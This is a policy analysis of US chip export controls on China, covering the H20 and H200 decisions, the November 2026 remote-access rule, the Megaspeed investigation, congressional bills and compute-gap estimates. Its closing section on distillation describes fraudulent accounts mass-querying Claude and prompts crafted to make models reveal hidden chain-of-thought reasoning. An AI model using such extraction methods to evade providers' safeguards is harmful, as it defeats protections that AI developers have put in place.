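The AI Diffusion Rule was much broader. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that it was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious users while letting countries that accepted security conditions obtain chips and models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind it.

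### Does catch-up make the controls tighter?

If catch-up worked as a ratchet, the controls would tighten after major Chinese advances and would not loosen while Chinese developers stayed close. The table partly supports the first prediction, since five of the seven tightenings followed a notable Chinese model. But all three loosenings also followed one, which contradicts the second prediction. Moonshot released Kimi K2 three days before Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales, and DeepSeek released V3.2 a week before President Trump allowed sales of the H200.

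Chinese companies now release notable models so often that one precedes almost any decision. A release shortly before a rule therefore doesn't show that the model prompted it, since officials also needed time to write the rule in response. Newspapers were reporting plans for the October 2023 rule two months before Huawei released its phone. DeepSeek published V3 less than three weeks before BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which is too little time to write a worldwide licensing system. Of the rules that tightened controls, only the H20 restriction and the November 2026 rule could plausibly have been responses to a particular Chinese model.

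The H200 decision is the strongest evidence that export controls do not simply ratchet tighter. In April 2025, the American government judged the H20 too dangerous to sell in China without a licence. Eight months later, with Chinese models still close behind, it agreed to allow sales of the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful by total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's calculating power. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and the H20 has 2,368.

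Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, says the controls have clearly expanded since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". They now cover more countries and rented computing, but the description fits less well for what China can buy, since BIS now considers applications for the H200 that it would previously have refused by default.

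### Why Washington loosened the controls in 2025

The best-supported explanation for the H20 reversal is trade bargaining. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, electronics and weapons. In April 2025, China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring licences to export seven of these metals, and some foreign factories soon ran short of magnets. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the government had included the H20 in its trade deal over magnets. His department administers the controls, so his account is stronger evidence than an inference from timing.

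The evidence linking the H200 decision to rare earths is less direct. China announced much wider rare-earth controls in October 2025, then agreed to suspend them for a year after Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of the month. Trump allowed H200 sales less than six weeks later. Easing chip controls may have helped preserve the truce, but Trump emphasised jobs and revenue when he announced the decision.

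Nvidia's commercial interests are another explanation. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. The US government also gained a financial interest in sales to China when it arranged to collect 15% of the revenue from the H20 and later 25% from the H200.

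Punto Informatico's *Jensen Huang ha ammesso l'arrivo delle GPU in Cina*, an Italian news report, says that Huang acknowledged to two House committees a $25 million donation towards Trump's White House ballroom. Nvidia received permission to sell the H200 to China some months after the donation. The timing doesn't show that the donation influenced the decision, especially as Nvidia had openly lobbied for access to China for years.

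Lutnick has also faced questions about his interests. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* reports a New York Times allegation that he tried to weaken the restrictions on chips for China. The allegation concerns a Malaysian data centre that expects to supply a Chinese technology company from 2027. The data centre's operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to run and his sons now lead.

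Another argument for selling was strategic. Huang told the House committees that restricting American chipmakers could strengthen Huawei, and compared this with the loss of American leadership in 5G mobile networks, according to Business Today's *‘I didn’t believe she was a Chinese spy…’*. On this view, the United States should accept that China will have good models and try to ensure they run on American chips. A narrowing gap between the two countries would then be a reason to sell more, because restrictions would shut Nvidia out of the market without keeping China far behind. The argument suits Nvidia, but the administration gave a similar reason for the H20 reversal.

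The terms for the H200 show that officials still worried about supplying a rival. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. An exporter must certify that American buyers have enough chips and that sales to China won't use factory capacity needed for American orders. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of shipments to American users (Federal Register, 2026). A laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and buyers must screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

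### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could apparently rent them abroad. The October 2023 rule prohibited unlicensed exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule left unclear whether this covered a company that only rented time on the chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and operators there built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

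BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to some foreign data centres in a rule released on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Aggregate TPP is the combined computing power that all such customers can use at the data centre and any other centres that share its work.

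Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. Nvidia's H100 and H200 can each perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so each has a TPP of about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). The National Law Review calculated how many chips it takes to exceed the threshold.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
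|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a low limit for training a frontier model. The 2,048 H800 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 had a combined TPP of about 32.4 million, or 2.7 times the threshold. A company with 757 comparable chips would need about five months to repeat that training run, which took DeepSeek just under two months. The new threshold is less than half what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import each year without a licence. How much the limit will delay Chinese models depends on how far compute, rather than published methods, holds them back.

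The rule also requires chip sellers to obtain information about a data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether Chinese owners control any of them. If the centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS will presume the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

The rule leaves some openings. Its text does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. Chinese companies can also rent more computing power for systems that only recommend products or content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

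The second main part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS says these countries have a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that buyers might secretly send the chips on to China. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the US government may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

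Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS has not identified which existing prohibition these licences would lift, so an operator may not know what it needs permission to do.

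Some operators may already have broken the 2023 rule as BIS now interprets it. BIS says the rule has always required a licence if a Chinese company was the main remote user of the chips, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that operated without a required licence to report themselves. But BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider did not ship any chips, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale doubts that existing law authorises everything in the new rule.

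Although the November rule tightened controls on chips, it formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the repeal removed a licence requirement for exporting the weights of some advanced models. This may matter little in practice, since a licence requirement would not stop anyone from stealing the weights.

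### Megaspeed and the timing of the rule

BIS issued the rule during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. The rentals appeared to be legal, but American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed also helped move the chips themselves into China, which would have required a licence.

The investigation into Megaspeed began in 2024, well before DeepSeek released R1. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS officials and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation, according to a government statement summarised in Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe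 Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*.

Newspapers have made more detailed allegations. The Financial Times found trade records showing that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, imported $4.6 billion of hardware from an American server maker between December 2024 and December 2025. Unnamed sources told the paper that many of the chips went on to China, where they sold for several times their normal price. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* repeats these findings and cites a Straits Times report that Indonesian police raided another subsidiary and found server racks without their chips.

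The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix received large shipments for eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department had permitted the shipments.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang told the House committees on 1 December that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Huang tells Congress he didn't compromise national security* (2026). Under questioning, he acknowledged for the first time, without naming Megaspeed, that some Nvidia chips had reached China. In May 2025, he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. Dan Traficonte, who studies technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that Nvidia could have made every effort to track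 its chips and still have missed a sophisticated scheme.

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which fell below the performance limits, and Washington extended the controls to cover them a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. The Trump administration required a licence to export it in April 2025, but said in July that it would grant licences. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case.

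Officials are unlikely to have written a 132-page rule in four days, so the scandal more likely settled an existing argument inside the administration. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and ordered the rule. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. Politico reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed it through, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

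Chinese catch-up still seems to have been part of the motive. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to its text, the rule will undermine the ability of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. But Kimi K3 had been out for four months when officials issued the rule, and Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for years. Fear of a closing gap therefore better explains why officials wanted such a rule than why they issued it that week.

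### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered several bills that would reduce the administration's freedom to loosen the controls or force it to extend them.

The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block licences to export advanced AI chips to China and other rivals, much as it can with foreign arms sales. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025, and his committee approved it the next month. The bill was a response to the president's loosening of controls in the H200 decision more than to any Chinese advance.

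The location checks in the Chip Security Act, if they worked, could show that chips had left a data centre in Malaysia, but not who was renting the chips that stayed there.

The MATCH Act is a bill that would press allies to adopt controls equivalent to American ones on the machines that make chips. The Netherlands and Japan produce some of the most important of these machines, and their rules are looser than American rules in some respects. Equivalent controls would slow China's own chip production but do little about the American chips it already has.

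The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to control access to chips through cloud computing. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the November rule. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient. A data centre that challenged the rule in court could use that history against the government.

Controls have support in both parties. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June calls "robust semiconductor technology controls" a bipartisan priority across several administrations. Despite agreement on the principle, some bills have not passed, and any that do not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

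### How Beijing has responded

China's early responses were mostly limited. It challenged the October 2022 controls at the World Trade Organization. Three days after the Biden administration announced the October 2023 rule, China said it would require licences to export some kinds of graphite, which is used in batteries. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls, China went further by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military and electronic uses. It suspended that ban in November 2025.

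China's most effective pressure on the United States came from restricting rare earth exports, although it first did so in response to tariffs. The United States needed rare earth magnets, so it eased its chip controls, at least for Nvidia's H20, rather than tightening them further as it would have in a spiral of mutual retaliation.

When Nvidia's H20 chip became available to China again in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible security flaws in it and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. They had reason to avoid depending on a product that Washington had banned and then allowed within four months. Their response weakens the case for selling chips to China to keep it reliant on them, since Beijing can choose not to rely on them.

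China objected to further American tightening in 2026. In June, its Commerce Ministry criticised a move by Washington to close what American officials called loopholes in the chip controls, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that on 17 November the ministry said the remote-access rule departed from the consensus between Trump and Xi. The ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked Washington to return to consultation. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026), so both governments had a reason to leave room for a bargain.

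## Whether chips or published methods limit the followers

Chip controls can slow Chinese developers only to the extent that those developers are short of chips. One view is that compute is the bottleneck, so restricting chips can preserve the capability gap. Another is that methods spread and improve so fast that a follower soon needs far fewer chips to do what the leader did, so controls gain the leader only months.

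Anthropic argues that chips limit the followers, because better algorithms multiply compute but don't replace it, and developers need compute to run the experiments that find them. A company with more chips should therefore end up with better methods too. The Allen Institute's expensive trial runs for Olmo 3 support this. Lennart Heim made a similar point in his interview with ChinaTalk, but he added that new ideas, which he called "compute multipliers", spread widely once somebody publishes them. He expected DeepSeek and academic researchers to find further improvements in reasoning models because the approach was new, and DeepSeek released R1 within weeks.

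### How a tenfold deficit shrinks

Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that the same capability takes less compute. The standard estimate of its pace comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. Using more than 200 test results from between 2012 and 2023, they found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

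Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to work on superintelligence, found a much faster rate for 2023 to 2025. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), he tracked the least training compute any model needed to reach a given score. That minimum fell 16- to 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged the results.

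Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and neither adds any chips. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, the follower can match the leader's current model after log 10 ÷ log r years.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Follower's shortfall after one year | Time to match the leader's present model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, slow end | 1.8-fold | 5.5-fold | 47 months |
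| Ho, central | 2.8-fold | 3.5-fold | 27 months |
| Ho, fast end | 5.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 17 months |
| Scher, low | 16-fold | None | 10 months |
| Scher, high | 60-fold | None | 7 months |

By the time a follower matches the leader's current capability, the leader will have moved on, because it can use the same methods on ten times as many chips. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a leader with 100 units of compute can do after a year what would once have taken 300, and a follower with 10 units can do what would have taken 30. The follower passes the leader's original 100 after about 25 months, when the leader has reached 1,000. Faster shared algorithmic progress reduces the number of months the follower is behind, but it doesn't close the tenfold gap.

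The two estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied how well models predict text. Scher used scores on a composite of benchmarks, which also reflect the training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Some of the progress he found may come from distillation or from tuning to public tests, and he described his analysis as quick and said it might contain major mistakes. In one case reported by Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the AI Index, the Allen Institute's OLMo 3.1 Think got results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this to better selection and cleaning of the training data.

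Evidence also suggests that large developers gain more than small ones from the same invention. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that Ho's estimate implies. Their experiments on small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from improvements whose benefit grows with scale, mainly the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use.

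If a new method doubled what a follower could do with its chips but tripled what the leader could do, a tenfold deficit would become fifteenfold. But the transformer dates from 2017, and both countries have long used it. Gundlach and his co-authors found that the gains from many other innovations depended little on scale, so their result doesn't show that the next innovation will favour whoever has the most chips.

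### What DeepSeek published and others stopped publishing

DeepSeek-V3 shows how published research moves between countries. Its basic design, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, builds on work that Google researchers published in 2017. In each layer that uses this design, V3 has 256 of these sub-networks and sends each token to eight of them, plus one more that processes every token. DeepSeek also trained the model to predict more than one token at a time, which builds on research from Meta.

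DeepSeek added methods of its own. It found a way to keep the sub-networks evenly busy without the penalty that is usually added during training and can make a model worse. It compressed the model's record of the text so far, reducing the memory needed to serve each user. It also did most of the calculation with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and reported that this changed the training error by less than 0.25%. To make up for the H800's slow links, it scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating.

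DeepSeek described all this in detail, and seven months later Moonshot used a very similar design for Kimi K2, with 384 sub-networks instead of 256. American developers could read the same paper, so publication helped the leader too.

Heim told ChinaTalk that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had largely stopped publishing detailed papers on model design about two years earlier, and that OpenAI had not disclosed a design since GPT-4. OpenAI has since released open-weight models, but not its flagships. Heim thought this secrecy was the worst of both worlds, because outside researchers could no longer learn from the companies' work, yet the companies had not secured it against spies, and someone could still pick up valuable ideas at the right parties in San Francisco.

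Anthropic says Chinese developers are also starting to keep their best models to themselves. If that continues, followers will learn less from published research and depend more on distillation, recruitment and theft.

### How large the deficit is

The American advantage in compute is probably nearer five- to sevenfold than tenfold. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance and China 15%, or five to one. The research firm Bernstein put China's AI compute in 2025 at 14% of America's, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese news report.

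All these figures are uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. Epoch AI puts the number through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100s). Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Epoch AI leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which a count by location credits to Malaysia or Indonesia. It also thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers.

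By a rough calculation, China's compute deficit would put its models about 9 to 12 months behind American ones. Worldwide AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If both countries' compute grows at that rate and methods improve at Ho's central rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute trails by about 12 months, one with a seventh by 10, and one with a fifth by 9. The better tests put Chinese models six to eight months behind. Ordinary progress in methods and more chips could therefore account for most of China's closeness, and distillation, rented chips or a faster rate of catch-up could account for the rest. This assumes that the largest Chinese and American training runs differ by the same ratio as the national totals, which they may not.

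China would be much further behind if it relied on its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million, and that the average Huawei chip will have about a seventh of the computing power of the average Nvidia chip. By this estimate, Huawei's output will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power.

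The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch estimates that Chinese factories can supply enough in 2026 for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Huawei is making half of its chips with slower memory and most of the rest with foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

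If China's total compute fell to 4% of America's and stayed there, the same rough calculation would give a lag of about 17 months, which is within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. But new production would take years to change the total that much, and China may also obtain American chips, legally or otherwise.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is more optimistic about the chips themselves. He told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind and that the sole problem was making enough of them, according to 聯合新聞網. He expected the shortage to last through 2028 and to ease considerably in about five years. Epoch AI describes the chips' software as buggy and poorly documented, but thinks developers can train on Chinese chips at extra cost. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. More recently, the delivery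 company Meituan claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible.

### Matching a model, serving it and running researchers

A follower needs much less compute to match a capability once than to use it widely. Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that one data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 40 times what DeepSeek used to train V3. In theory, it could repeat V3's final training run in a day and a half, but it has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

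Serving a model takes more compute as it gains users and gives longer answers. In ChinaTalk, Heim gives the example of a model that reasons for ten seconds instead of one, and so occupies its chips ten times as long. A company short of chips might be able to serve only 1 million people instead of 10 million. It would then collect less data and less revenue, and have less to spend on chips for its next model.

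Moonshot ran into this problem twice. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that soon after releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025, the company publicly acknowledged users' complaints that the model was very slow. A year later, two days after launching Kimi K3, it suspended new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, Liu reports in *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*. Moonshot could clearly train a model without having the capacity to serve everyone who wanted it. But the suspension doesn't prove that export controls caused the shortage, because any company can underestimate demand and American developers are short of chips too. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls chip production a binding constraint on building AI computing capacity.

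Releasing the weights partly gets around the problem, because companies with more chips can run the model for their own customers. Mint suggests this helps explain why Chinese developers release so many open-weight models. Releasing the weights does less to raise Moonshot's income. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

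An intelligence agency could search for software flaws with relatively few copies of a model, so matching the leader's model might give it most of what it wants. An army or an economy that used AI for everything would need many more copies, and therefore far more chips to run them.

Chips would matter even more if AI systems did most AI research. Heim reasons that a company with ten times the compute has ten times as many AI "employees". Research may not speed up tenfold, however. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute gives about 3.2 times the speed. Even so, a follower that caught up could soon fall behind again, because the leader could use more copies of the same model to develop the next one. The argument that fast following calms competition between states depends on followers continuing to catch up, and a large compute deficit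 makes that less certain.

### The delays of November 2026

Chinese developers appeared to be slowing down in late November 2026. Reuters' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot, who blamed American companies for making their models harder to distil and Washington's recent restrictions on renting chips abroad.

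| Reported effect | Cause given | Already happening by 26 November? |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.5 behind its November schedule | Partly safeguards against distillation | Yes |
| Slower development at Moonshot | Safeguards against distillation | Yes |
| GLM-5.5 delayed to early 2027 or later | Restrictions on compute | No, a forecast |
| Moonshot's major releases a year or more apart instead of six months | Loss of all overseas compute | No, a conditional forecast |

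The rule on rented chips was only a week old, and data centres that already served Chinese customers had until February to obtain licences, so it can't explain much of a delay to a model due that month. Ordinary difficulties might explain much of it, since GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the base model for GLM-5.4, a smaller model that Z.ai released on 23 November.

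The rule may already have affected plans for later models. Reuters cites reports that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Moonshot was looking for more capacity in Europe. If it lost all overseas compute, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027.

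Blocking distillation was only partly effective. Anthropic said on 12 October that new safeguards had cut by 90 to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that distillers could extract (Reuters, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). Later that month, The Indian Express relayed a report that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models (*DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*). By November, Moonshot had also turned to models from Google and Meta, according to Reuters' source. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

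In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that less distillation would soon slow intermediate releases, which depend on refining an existing model, while less compute would slow the large initial training runs behind flagships. Z.ai's experience fits this imperfectly, because it released its intermediate model, and blocked distillation reportedly delayed its flagship. The two restrictions also interact, because a developer that can't take training data from a rival's model has to use chips to produce more of its own.

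Longer intervals between a developer's releases would increase its lag for part of each cycle. A model that is six months behind at release is 12 months behind just before a successor arrives six months later, or 18 months behind if the successor takes a year. The national lag would grow less if other Chinese developers released models in between.

Those developers don't all depend on the same chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall further behind than the other two in 2027, lost compute will be the more likely cause. If all four slow down by similar amounts, blocked distillation will be the more plausible explanation. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks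 the move to Chinese chips could eventually make the industry less vulnerable to foreign controls.

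## Training on a rival's model outputs

Chinese developers have clearly used distillation on a large scale, but experiments, release dates and a rough calculation suggest that it saves them a few months and does not account for most of their progress. A US official, however, told Reuters that Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

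### How distillation works

A developer first collects questions it wants its own model to answer well, such as programming tasks. It sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and records the answers. It then removes wrong or badly written answers, often using a program or another model. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers piece by piece, much as models learn from web pages.

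The term "distillation" once had a narrower meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces it to a 2015 method in which a student model learned to match the probabilities a teacher model gave to every possible output. Companies that sell access to a model normally hide those probabilities, so a rival has to work with the text alone.

A distillation project can be small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

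CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that besides answering questions, a teacher model can remove errors from the student's other training data or grade the student's work during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for its successes. Grading by a strong model is most useful when a simple program can't judge the result, such as when the student has converted a large piece of software into another programming language.

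The most valuable outputs include the teacher model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it produces before its final answer. Many American companies hide or summarise this reasoning, so distillers write prompts intended to make the models output it in full.

### What the student learns

Early experiments found that models trained on another model's outputs copied its style much more easily than its knowledge. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the models did no better than before this training, and some did worse.

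Copying one narrow skill worked much better than copying general ability. After training on about 6,000 ChatGPT examples of factual questions about Wikipedia topics, a student model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Starting from a larger base model (one trained on a huge body of text, with no further training) improved general ability far more than adding ChatGPT data did.

Reasoning has proved easier to transfer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model, giving each many attempts at every problem. Training on DeepSeek-R1's answers enabled the model to solve problems that the original could not solve in many attempts, but reinforcement learning did not. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that training on even a small number of distilled examples could beat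 reinforcement learning on the same base model.

DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen models on answers from its own model, R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses the Qwen models' scores to show how much of R1's performance remains as the trained model gets smaller.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (advanced science) |
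|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept nearly all of R1's score on MATH but lost almost a third of its score on GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for these results several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Because these estimates differ so much, neither test alone is a good guide to general ability. From a wider range of evidence, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation makes compute several times more effective, which is less than the tenfold advantage the richest developers have over many of their rivals.

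A model trained on a rival's outputs also needs a lot of training that those outputs can't supply. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, describes distillation, or training on another model's answers, as the start of a long process that includes extensive reinforcement learning in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He thinks distillation matters less than it did because reinforcement learning now contributes more of a model's final performance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) calls distillation a fantastic way to start a model reasoning but "far from being the primary driver of progress for Chinese labs".

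### The first accusations

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said that it knew of groups in China trying to copy American models through distillation and was reviewing whether DeepSeek had done so, according to Asia Financial. OpenAI also said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

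DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* paper partly addresses whether the company trained on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek said that R1's base model had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, although some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The company also said that it had not deliberately added OpenAI's output in the last part of pre-training. These statements cover only pre-training, but distillation is most useful in later stages.

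In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI again accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work and said it had detected new methods of evading its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also linked some of the accounts to DeepSeek employees, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

Eleven days later, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CNAS cites an estimate by Lambert that these exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The last column of the table divides that total among the three companies in proportion to their number of exchanges, which assumes that their exchanges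 were equally long on average.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored subjects | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, computer use, image recognition | 32 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of software tools | 122 to 325 billion |

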